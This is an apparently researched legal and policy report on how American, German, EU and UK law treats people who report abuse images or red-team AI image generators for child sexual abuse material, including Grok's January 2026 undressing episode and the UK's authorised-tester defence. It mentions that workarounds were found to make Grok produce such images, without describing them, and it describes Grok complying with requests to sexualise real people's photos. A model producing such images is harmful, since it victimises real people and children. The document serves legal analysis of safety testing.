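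A school that receives the image has no clear immunity for forwarding it, even to the police. American prosecutors are unlikely to charge a head teacher for that, and the defence for people with fewer than three images might cover possessing it. But a cautious school would describe the image to the police and let them collect it.

### A developer who found abuse images in a dataset

People who find abuse images by accident are also not on the list, unless the images show them. Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app that detects nudity in images. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public dataset that many academic papers cite, in his Google Drive.

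On July 31, 2025, Google suspended Russo's account for material involving the sexual abuse of a child. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he lost fourteen years of email and the services that ran his apps. He appealed the same day and explained where the images came from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. It restored the account only after a reporter asked about it, and said its review should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious".

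Russo had meanwhile told NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tip line. The charity investigated and reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that the dataset of more than 700,000 images contained nearly 680 known or suspected to be abusive or harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified. The site hosting the dataset had offered it since June 2019 and removed the images after the charity sent a notice.

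That is about one image in a thousand, so a researcher could use NudeNet for a long time without seeing one. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset's images. Those researchers may have had illegal files on their computers for years. They had a defence as long as they didn't know about the files, but the charity's announcement gave them reason to check. They could not use the defence for people with fewer than three such images, because the dataset contained over a hundred.

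Google, rather than a court, punished Russo, and the law makes such mistakes likely. A large provider risks an $850,000 fine if it knowingly fails to report, while section 2258B protects it if it reports an innocent person. Section 2258A doesn't require it to close the account, but keeping a suspected offender as a customer is also a risk. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) describes a similar earlier mistake by Google, in which a parent lost an account after photographing a child's infection for a doctor.

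An AI tester who stores output in the cloud should expect the same treatment. Russo could at least say that his images came from a public dataset someone else had compiled, whereas a tester would have to explain the prompts that produced the output.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) protects some of the disclosures that the REPORT Act leaves out, though mostly for other kinds of image. The 2025 law makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. Publishing a fake of an adult is a crime only if the person did not consent and the publisher intended or caused harm. For images of minors, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass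 or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

The offence is publishing the image, so a tester who checks whether a model will undress an adult in a photograph does not commit it if they keep the result private.

The Act exempts a disclosure that someone makes reasonably and in good faith:

- to law enforcement;
- in documents for a legal proceeding;
- for medical care or a legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose;
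- to report unlawful content or meet a legal or professional obligation;
- to seek help after receiving an unsolicited intimate image.

The new offence separately exempts a disclosure reasonably intended to help the person in the picture. These exceptions are close to what victims, parents, researchers and schools would want from a law on CSAM. But the offence excludes child pornography and the obscene images covered by section 1466A. Both remain under older statutes, which have no such list of exceptions. Dean Boland, the lawyer who altered photographs of two girls for use as court exhibits, would therefore still be liable, even though the new offence has an exception for legal proceedings.

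If classmates make a fake picture of a girl, the 2025 exceptions let her parent show it to the school in good faith, provided it shows nudity but is not explicit enough to be child pornography. The exceptions don't apply to a more explicit picture, so the parent has to classify the image correctly before deciding whom to ask for help.

The Act's removal procedure is more useful to victims. Platforms that mainly host users' content had until May 19, 2026 to set one up. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a written request with a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that they believe in good faith that the image is non-consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.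 Victims can send a link, so they don't have to keep or transmit the image.

Removing an image can also destroy the victim's evidence. A platform that reports the image to NCMEC must preserve what it reported for a year, but if it only deletes the image, a victim who obeyed the law by not saving a copy may have little to show the police.

The procedure covers only intimate images, which an earlier law defines mainly by nudity, sexual fluids and sexual acts, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini often falls outside it. DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that it also does not oblige an AI company to stop its model from making a new version of an image that a platform has just removed.

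### Counting Grok's images in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs others had posted. Grok replied publicly with the results. The requests surged after Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. X then limited the feature to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing.

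Several outside groups measured what Grok had produced. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, published an early analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (2026). The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each made their own estimate.

| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | Google's Gemini model judged clothing and apparent age; manual checks | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
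| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | One AI model found women, another judged sexual content; manual checks | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to about January 8 | AI-assisted analysis and manual review | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH scaled its 101 images up to an estimated total of 23,338. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The judgements behind each image are a larger source of uncertainty. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and that it did not look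 at the prompts, so it couldn't say how many images were alterations of real photographs. Bouchaud checked the young-looking people by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them apparently under five. His rate was less than a third of CCDH's, though most of his sample came from before the surge.

Neither figure is a count of CSAM, although 9to5Mac's *EU also investigating as Grok generated 23,000 CSAM images in 11 days* treated CCDH's estimate as one. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for abuse images, found clearly criminal pictures of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark web forum said they had made with Grok. But Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the foundation had found nothing comparable from Grok on X. DiResta and Szóka thought the images users had requested of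 a 14-year-old actress probably did not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

The groups behind these counts avoided one legal problem by studying images that other people had asked for. Bouchaud documented the worst outputs but did not publish them. His organisation later examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found more images of people who might be minors. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) says that the organisation sent these images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French hotline that is an official "trusted flagger" of illegal content under EU law.

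An American researcher who copied this method would take a considerable risk. Someone who downloads 20,000 unfiltered images cannot know in advance whether any are illegal. Bouchaud also had Gemini assess each image, which in the United States would mean sending possible CSAM to Google, which has a duty to report it. Google might well respond as it did to Russo. Section 2258B would not protect the researcher, even if they reported the images to NCMEC.

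According to *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, its analysts took 15 minutes on January 9 to identify two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM with Grok, and they reported these to X. One staff member also gave Grok's website a childhood photograph of themselves and received a version in a bikini. This was considerate, since it involved nobody else's picture. But US law treats a person whose childhood photograph is used in an altered image as an identifiable minor. The tester had no control over how explicit the image would be, and a more explicit one could have left them holding an illegal image of a real child.

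Grok's replies on X were also unusually easy to study because both the requests and the answers were public. Without writing a prompt, Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during one ten-minute period and found that Grok complied with about one in five, as Hendrix recounts. Conversations on Grok's own website and app are private unless a user shares a link. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* had to rely on about 1,200 such links, and found much more explicit material there. Most chatbots also keep conversations private, so outsiders usually have to prompt a chatbot themselves to learn how often it refuses.

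## Germany's prosecution of people who kept images to warn others

Between July 2021 and June 2024, German prosecutors could not drop even a minor case over a child abuse image if they could prove it. Some of the people they pursued were parents and teachers who had forwarded an image to warn somebody about it. Parliament has since lowered the penalties, but forwarding such an image is still a crime.

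### The one-year minimum

Section 184b of the German Criminal Code covers sexual images of children under 14. Parliament tightened it in June 2021 after a series of abuse scandals, according to *Sexting im Strafrecht*, a podcast page from the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI. The new law set prison terms of one to ten years for distributing an image and one to five years for possessing one. Courts could previously punish possession with a fine.

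The new minimum sentence also limited prosecutors' discretion. German prosecutors generally have to pursue any offence they can prove. The main exception is a pair of rules that let them drop minor cases, sometimes in return for a payment, but those rules don't apply to offences with a minimum sentence of one year or more. Unlike an American prosecutor, a German one who sympathised with a suspect could therefore no longer drop the case.

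A judge at Munich's local court thought this was unconstitutional. He had specialised in such cases since 2005 and handled about 75 a year. In AG München's *Vorlagebeschluss wegen Bedenken hinsichtlich der Verfassungsmäßigkeit des geänderten Strafrahmens des § 184b* (2022), he suspended a trial and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the law.

He said that a case harms the accused even before the sentence. Police usually search the home and take every phone and computer, which an expert then spends months examining. A convicted person pays for the examination, typically €3,000 to €6,000 and in one case almost €20,000. Civil servants, who include many teachers in Germany, lose their post and pension rights as soon as a one-year sentence becomes final.

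The judge adapted an example from a real case. A man of 22 kisses a girl at her birthday party, shortly before midnight and her fourteenth birthday. Another guest photographs the kiss and posts the picture in the party's WhatsApp group. On the judge's reading, the guest has distributed child pornography and must go to prison for at least a year, though a court might suspend the sentence. So must everyone in the group who understands what the picture shows and does not delete it at once. (The kiss was real, and the court had dropped that case under the old law. The photograph was the judge's addition.)

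### A parent in Munich

The woman whose trial the judge suspended had no criminal record and had confessed to distributing an image. She was angry about something an eight-year-old had done. The judge was sure she had no sexual interest in children and thought she probably wanted to expose the child to other parents. So she isn't a clear example of someone giving a warning, and the judge said she had gone much too far.

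He was more troubled by the relative penalties for her two offences. Exposing a person by sharing a humiliating picture carries a fine or up to two years in prison. Distributing the same picture as child pornography carried one to ten years, although that was hardly her aim.

Her lawyers argued necessity, a defence for people who break the law to avert a greater danger, but the judge rejected it. He also thought that if she had mistakenly believed she was acting legally, this would at most reduce her sentence, because she could have found out that she was breaking the law. As with Lawrence Matthews, the American journalist, the court could believe her motive but could not acquit her because of it. The Constitutional Court dealt with the referral in March 2023 and left the law in force.

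The government's explanatory notes to the 2024 amendment said that the people caught by the law were often teachers, or parents of older children, who had found an image on a child's phone. They had sent it to other parents, colleagues or the head of the school to warn them.

Official advice leaves such people little room. *Mach dein Handy nicht zur Waffe* (2026), the Bavarian justice ministry's guide for teachers and parents, warns that failing to delete an image promptly after receiving it counts as possession. A leaflet from the teachers' association DPhV (2024) tells teachers who receive such an image to inform the head and the police or prosecutors immediately. If a pupil has the image, the leaflet suggests getting the pupil to switch the phone off and walking with them to the head's office, which is sensible because the teacher never handles the image. But a parent who wants to show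 other parents what is circulating cannot lawfully show them the image.

### What the 2024 amendment changed

The amendment took effect on June 28, 2024. It cut the minimum sentence for distribution to six months and for possession to three months, and left the maximums at ten and five years, according to a Federal Court of Justice decision published by Omnilex (2024). Both minimums are now below one year, so prosecutors can drop minor cases again.

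The government said it needed the change most for people who had clearly acted to end, prevent or help solve someone else's offence, without sexual interest. It also wanted milder outcomes for teenagers, and it kept the high maximum penalties for serious offenders.

In *Das Gesetz zur Anpassung der Mindeststrafen bei den Besitzdelikten § 184b StGB* (2024), the legal scholar Anja Schmidt finds the amendment proportionate but argues that parliament should have returned both the minimum and maximum sentences to their pre-2021 levels.

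The amendment did not create a safe harbour. A teacher who forwards an image still commits the same offence, and the police can still search her home and take her devices. But a prosecutor can now drop the case, perhaps after she pays a sum of money, and she has a good chance of keeping her job if the case goes ahead. Parliament could have exempted people who share an image only to stop abuse, but it left these cases to prosecutors' judgement. An exemption would have been difficult to write because people who trade images could also claim they were raising the alarm.

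### The exception for official and professional duties

Section 184b does contain one real exception, in paragraph 5. It covers acts that serve exclusively to carry out one of the following lawfully:

1. state functions;
2. tasks under an agreement with a competent state authority;
3. official or professional duties.

The exception applies to obtaining and possessing an image and to giving another person access to it. It is broader than the American defence for people with fewer than three images, which covers only possession. The most natural reading is that someone who generates a realistic image of an invented child for a test "obtains" it, so the exception could in principle cover prompting the model for the image, keeping it in a log and giving a colleague a copy. The exception does not cover publishing images, making them in order to publish them, or recording real abuse.

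A researcher commissioned by a state authority to test a model has the best claim, which falls under the second heading. The agreement would have to cover generating images, and the researcher would have to stay within its terms. A university researcher who chose the project independently would have to rely on professional duty, which is harder because choosing to study something does not in itself create a duty to study it.

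A company tester's position is less clear. Testing is the tester's job, and the company has good legal reasons to want it done. But the exception requires the duty to be carried out lawfully, and an employer presumably can't create a right to handle abuse images by writing it into a job description. A prosecutor could also argue that proxy tests would have been enough. If the tester kept a few images for a conference talk, possessing them would no longer serve only that duty.

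Volunteers and most parents have no professional duty to rely on, so only an agreement with the authorities would help them.

Since 2020, a separate exception in paragraph 6 has let German police investigators use computer-generated abuse images in undercover work, for instance to enter forums that demand an image from each new member. The images must not depict real events or use a picture of a real child, and a court generally has to approve the operation. German law therefore already allows such images to be generated for a protective purpose, but only by a small group of officials whom a court can supervise.

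### How German law treats AI users and providers

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* applies section 184b to AI models. For the study, two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed invented scenarios, then met to settle their differences. They concluded that the user who asks for a realistic abuse image is the main offender. German criminal law does not punish companies, but the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user.

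This requires intent, but a person can have enough of it by foreseeing that users will make abuse images and accepting the risk. Much then depends on what the provider did:

| Fact about the model or service | Effect on the provider's liability, according to the study |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art safeguards | Liability is unlikely if they reduce the risk to a tolerable level |
| Terms of use that forbid abuse images | No protection, and the ban may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
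| Servers outside Germany | No protection, because German law reaches some offences committed entirely abroad |
| Stored user images | No liability until the provider knows of an illegal image, then a duty to act without delay |
| Sale of user histories | The provider may be a main offender if it knows they contain abuse images |

The safeguards must be up to date whenever a user gains access, meaning each time they send a request to a hosted model or download a model. A researcher who puts a model in a permanent archive may therefore be unable to keep it compliant. If someone else modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that person, though the original developer could still be liable.

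The study recommends red-teaming as one of the safeguards but does not address whether the red team may produce illegal images. A provider that never tests its model may appear to have accepted the risk, but testing may itself break section 184b. Testing also shows the provider what the model can do, so if the provider then releases the model without fixing the problem, the test report becomes evidence against it.

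The study finds, however, that a user commits no offence under German law by making plainly artistic images, such as drawings, with no intention of disseminating them. A tester in Germany could therefore check whether a model's filters stop cartoon images of abuse, though the same test could be a crime in the United States. The result would be weaker evidence about photorealistic images, which a provider may filter differently.

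Prosecutors helped write the study, so it is a reasonable guide to how a German prosecutor might think. Its conclusions about providers are predictions, and the researchers knew of no pending case against one. They cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because the internet provider's customers had accessed abuse images through it. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

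### The EU's new directive

The European Union is replacing its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which sets minimum standards for national criminal law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on June 22, 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). Parliament's civil liberties committee approved it on November 4, but the full Parliament and the Council still had to formally adopt it (legislative tracker BILL, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*). Member states will then have three years to change their laws (The Brussels Times, *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*).

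One dispute was whether people could keep AI-generated images for personal use. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, opposed any exception for this. In *No Loopholes*, it asked how the authorities could tell personal use from distribution when one person might hold hundreds of generated images. According to IWF (2026), the agreement makes it a crime to possess AI-generated abuse images. European law is moving in the opposite direction from the Seventh Circuit, which in *Anderegg* protected possession at home. The IWF's question is also a problem for testers, whose logs may look much like an offender's collection.

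The directive will also make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems built to produce CSAM. In *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, Jeroen Lenaers (2026), who led Parliament's negotiations, stresses that this offence depends on intent and design and does not target general-purpose or open models. This offers some reassurance to ordinary developers, but less to a red team that wants to know how easily someone could retrain an open model to make abuse images. The most direct test is to retrain one, which means adapting a system for the purpose the directive forbids.

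The exemptions mostly concern organisations that receive and remove images. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* lists a clear exemption for hotlines among the main points of the deal, and BILL's summary includes one for authorised organisations that act in the public interest. Neither mentions testing AI models. ECPAT International's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* says technical work on the text was due to continue after June, so the final wording could still matter.

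The Council of the EU's earlier negotiating position, *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2024), gives the fullest account of how such exemptions might work. The directive punishes acts committed "without right", and *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* explained that this phrase lets member states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. States would also decide which organisations to authorise, and whether to authorise a whole organisation or only selected staff. It described these organisations as receiving reports, analysing images, searching public websites and helping to remove material, all of which involve images that already exist.

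If the final text keeps this approach, a member state could probably treat AI testing as a scientific purpose, or approve testers in advance as the United Kingdom now does, but it would not have to do either. A company might then be allowed to run a test in one country but commit an offence by sending the log to a colleague in Germany.

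## The UK defence for authorised testers

In April 2026 the British Parliament gave ministers a power to protect approved testers who generate abuse images to find out what an AI model can do. Neither American federal law nor German law has anything so specific. But the power has no effect until ministers write regulations under it, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had. Testers in the UK therefore still depend on offences and defences written long before modern image generators existed.

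### Why prompting for an image counts as making it

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence in England and Wales to take or make an indecent photograph of a child. The maximum sentence is ten years. An amendment in 1994 added "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs. This category includes realistic AI output, even if the child in it does not exist. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats such images like real photographs.

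The courts have read "make" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a man who downloaded abuse images for his own use had made them, not merely possessed them, even though somebody else had created the pictures. The court reasoned that to make something is to cause it to exist, and that downloading or printing an image creates a copy that did not exist before. In *R v Smith and R v Jayson* (2002), the same court held that deliberately opening an image on a screen was enough, if the person knew that it was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child.

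If downloading an image counts as making it, generating one certainly does. A prompt that the model refuses may still be an attempt, because English law punishes acts that are "more than merely preparatory" to a crime. Even if an innocent prompt produced the image, deliberately saving another copy would probably count as making an image.

The 1978 Act gives people who distribute or show an image a defence if they can prove a "legitimate reason", and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 does the same for people who possess one. Neither defence covers making an image. A tester with a good reason might therefore be allowed to keep an image and show it to a colleague, but have no such defence for generating it. After *Bowden*, the same gap affects people who never generate images, because they can hardly study one online without copying it.

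In 2003 Parliament added a defence for anyone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A red team could argue that finding a hole in a filter prevents crime, but a prosecutor could reply that making the image was not necessary, because some companies make do with proxy tests. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring a case under the 1978 Act. An honest tester at a known company would therefore probably never face trial, though the company's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

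### The lecturer who said he was doing research

*Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000) is the main English case on an academic who claimed research as a legitimate reason for having abuse images. Atkins, a university lecturer, had deliberately saved some images on a work computer. His browser had automatically stored others in a cache, a temporary folder he did not know about.

The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possessing such images, and treated this as a question of fact in each case. A court has to decide whether the defendant is a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material, or someone with an unhealthy interest who is pretending to do research. The judges told courts to be sceptical. The magistrate had not believed Atkins, and the High Court did not overturn that finding.

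He won on the cached images because possession requires knowledge, and he didn't know he had them. But the court applied *Bowden* to the images he had saved deliberately and treated him as having made them, so even a genuine research project would not have given him the legitimate-reason defence.

English law is more lenient here than American law, under which the journalist Lawrence Matthews could not put his motive to a jury. An AI tester could explain the project, produce the protocol and call the employer as a witness. But the explanation would help only with the log and the copy, and the "no alternative" standard is hard to meet for anyone who could have run a proxy test first. The court also decides this only after the researcher has been arrested and has probably had their home and office searched.

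### How the Internet Watch Foundation works within the law

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, have to open and copy abuse images every working day to do their job. Under *Bowden*, this counts as making indecent images.

People who handle abuse images in order to report or remove them rely on the crime-prevention defence of 2003 and on a 2004 memorandum of understanding between the Crown Prosecution Service and the national body for police chiefs. The memorandum explains how police and prosecutors will treat them. Under it, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a proper place to send reports. For others, such as a company's network administrators, the relevant factors include how quickly they reported an image and how securely they kept it.

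This arrangement has worked for two decades, but it rests partly on prosecutors' guidance, which they can revise. It also concerns images that already exist, and does not clearly let an IWF analyst ask a model for a new one. IWF (2025) complained that legal restrictions made it difficult to test AI products because a test might inadvertently produce criminal images. The IWF therefore wanted a new defence, although it already had perhaps the best legal protection of any hotline in the country.

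### What sections 111 and 112 allow

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that "provide defences to relevant offences" for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The test must have one of two purposes:

1. Investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to help create it.
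2. Testing whether someone could use a technology to create prohibited material, or to help create it.

The first purpose suits an investigator who has found a suspicious adaptor on a model-sharing site, and the second suits a developer who wants to know whether its ordinary image generator will produce abuse images for a determined user. Both cover activities "in connection with" the test, so regulations could protect keeping logs and copies as well as prompting the model.

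Neither purpose clearly covers developing detection tools. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on open legal and technical problems (NCII is non-consensual intimate images), describes a hypothetical research team that has built a tool for spotting models specialised in CSAM but cannot lawfully test it on real CSAM. The team could argue that it is investigating how someone adapted a model. A team that wanted to train an image filter on generated abuse images would have a weaker case, because it would be testing the filter rather than the generator.

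The regulations may also provide for:

- conditions on each authorisation, which ministers can write into the regulations or set individually;
- changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation;
- penalties for breaking a condition, including new criminal offences punishable with a fine;
- fees to recover the government's costs.

The Act leaves almost every important detail to the regulations. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the power to the House of Lords, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Yet under section 111 the regulations "may" provide for conditions, but do not have to. The section also does not specify who must prove what. The accused must prove other defences in the Act, and if the regulations take the same approach, an authorised tester would at least have an official document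 to produce.

A tester's protection also depends on how the regulations treat mistakes. Suppose the conditions require her to delete every image within 30 days and she deletes one on the 31st. The regulations might make this a separate offence punishable by a fine, or they might withdraw the defence, in which case she could face up to five years in prison for possessing an illegal image. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* suggests the milder approach. It says that "some form of criminal recourse" with a maximum penalty of a fine may be needed for authorised testers who break the conditions, but it does not say that a fine would be the only penalty.

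Regulations can provide defences only to criminal offences. They would not stop a civil claim by someone whose photograph a tester had altered, like the one two American families brought against Dean Boland. They also do not oblige a company to let an authorised tester use its model.

### Which offences the defence can cover

Section 112 lists the "relevant offences" separately for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The table compares some of the English and Welsh offences with the existing legitimate-reason defences.

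| Offence | How a tester might commit it | Existing legitimate-reason defence | On the section 112 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a realistic indecent image of a child | Prompting a model for one | No | Yes |
| Distributing or showing one | Sending the output to a colleague | Yes | Yes |
| Possessing one | Keeping the log | Yes | Yes |
| Possessing a prohibited image of a child, such as a cartoon | Keeping non-photographic output | Yes | Yes |
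| Possessing extreme pornography | Keeping realistic output that shows, for example, life-threatening sexual violence | Yes | Yes |
| Making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator (not in force as of August 2026) | Retraining an open model to see whether it can be done | No | Yes |
| Possessing or publishing images covered by sections 67E and 67H (not in force as of August 2026) | Keeping the output or sending it to a colleague | Yes | No |

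The list goes well beyond images of children. It includes creating, requesting or sharing a fake intimate image of an adult, publishing obscene articles, sending indecent messages over a public network, and possessing pornographic images of strangulation. Another entry, possessing a "paedophile manual", concerns text that gives advice or guidance about abusing children. A chatbot could write such a manual for a tester, who would then possess it.

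The defence does not cover terrorism offences, so it could not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot will write a bomb-making guide. It does not cover computer misuse offences either.

More strangely, the defence also omits two new pornography offences in the same Act. Section 67E, which the Act adds to the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, covers pornographic images of sex between relatives. Section 67H covers realistic images of sexual activity in which a participant is, or pretends to be, under 16. A test for child abuse images could easily produce pictures that fall under section 67H, such as an apparent adult dressed as a schoolgirl. The tester would then need a separate defence for that part of the log.

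The omission of sections 67E and 67H from the list is less serious than it looks, because they criminalise possession and publication but not making, and both offer a legitimate-reason defence. That does not explain the omission, since the list includes several other offences with the same defence. The new offences may have come too late in the bill's passage for anyone to update the list. Ministers can add the offences to the list by regulation.

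### The new offence of having an image-generator

The 2026 Act also creates an offence aimed at the tools used to make abuse images. Offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and then use or sell it. Making the images was already illegal, but having the model was not. The new section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA means child sexual abuse), with up to five years in prison. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence can also be guilty.

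The UK government's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets people who optimise models specifically to create abuse images, not ordinary developers. The offence's wording mostly supports this, because a general-purpose model is not "made or adapted" for that use. But a red team that retrains such a model to see how easily an offender could make it produce abuse images has adapted it for the prohibited use, and the offence does not require a sexual motive.

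Someone charged under section 46A has a defence if they prove that they acted:

- to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings;
- as a member of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, for the purposes of that body's functions;
- for Ofcom, the communications regulator, as part of its online safety work.

Narrower defences cover people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it too long, and people who had no reason to suspect what they had. Neither defence covers making or adapting a generator.

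Safety research is not on the list as such, and there is no general defence of legitimate reason. A researcher could try to rely on crime prevention, which is somewhat easier to argue than under the 1978 Act because section 46A does not require the conduct to have been necessary. The factsheet describes testing a generator's capabilities as a way "to prevent future crime", but it does so when explaining why organisations need the Secretary of State's permission. This suggests that the government does not expect researchers to rely on the crime prevention defence alone, though a court might see it differently.

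Sections 111 and 112 are in force, but section 46A was not yet in force as of August 2026. If ministers bring section 46A into force before they make the testing regulations, a charity that holds suspect models for study will be worse off than before the Act, because it will face a new offence with only the crime-prevention defence to rely on.

### How the power grew in November 2025

The bill already contained a smaller power in clause 63, which created the image-generator offence. According to the UK Government's memorandum, ministers could have authorised tests, and related acts such as keeping information, to investigate CSA image-generators. They would have carried out the tests themselves or named the testers in regulations.

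On November 12, 2025 the government proposed replacing this with what became sections 111 and 112. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) told the opposition that the new version would add other kinds of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The new version also let ministers authorise individual testers without naming each one in regulations.

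The government's main reason was that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. That is a fair description of the problem after *Bowden*, and in giving it the government acknowledged a problem with its own criminal law.

The supporting figures were less clear. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) said that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. These IWF figures count webpages, which can each hold many images. The number of individual AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The trend has since become clearer,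 with IWF finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Another reason ministers left the details to regulations was that the technology changes quickly, and they wanted to approve new testers without waiting for another Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum describes as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

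A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why the UK government should control a defence to Scottish crimes. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that the UK government wanted one set of criteria and safeguards because differing rules would create legal uncertainty for testers. The UK government must consult Scottish ministers but does not need their consent; it said that requiring consent could delay the scheme. The Scottish government agreed that a separate power might slow down approvals for organisations based in Scotland. Under a single regime, a company could send a log from London to Edinburgh without checking whether the recipient had a different kind of permission. The EU's new directive does not guarantee this between member states.

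### Nobody appears to have authorisation yet

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, and sections 111 and 112 were among the provisions that took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. This brought into force the power to make regulations, but did not give anyone a defence they could use.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (November 2026) says the defence "has yet to be implemented". It adds that none of the jurisdictions it discusses gives researchers a widely operational and lawful way to study whether systems can generate CSAM. No draft regulations or authorisations had been found by early December. The Act sets no deadline for regulations and does not require ministers to make them.

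A few months' delay is not surprising, because the conditions are hard to set. A ban on keeping any image, for example, would make leaks unlikely, but nobody could then check the tester's judgement of what an image showed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, is working on the conditions with the Home Office. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says they will consult people from industry, child protection, law enforcement and universities. The safeguards are meant to stop images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

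The government's announcement named AI developers and charities such as the IWF among those who might qualify. Its memorandum says ministers could authorise officials in the Home Office or another department, which would presumably allow AISI to run tests. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

### The AISI and Thorn protocol

In December 2025 AISI and the child-protection charity Thorn published *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a protocol on preventing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material. It is for companies that develop models and for platforms that host them or make them available.

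The protocol gives developers principles for making it harder to prompt or adapt a model to produce abuse images. For hosting platforms, it suggests monitoring, controls on who can download a model, and procedures for responding to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model outputs. Thorn (2025) says the protocol covers the whole life of a system, from training to content moderation, and builds on the charity's earlier principles for AI companies.

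AISI presents the protocol as a companion to the testing power. An authorised test may reveal a weakness in a model, and the protocol contains advice for the company on what to do about it. The protocol also matters for models that no authorised tester will examine. AISI acknowledges that testing a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when people can download the model and run it on their own computers. An offender can retrain such a model after it has passed every test, so the protocol includes recommendations for hosting platforms as well as developers.

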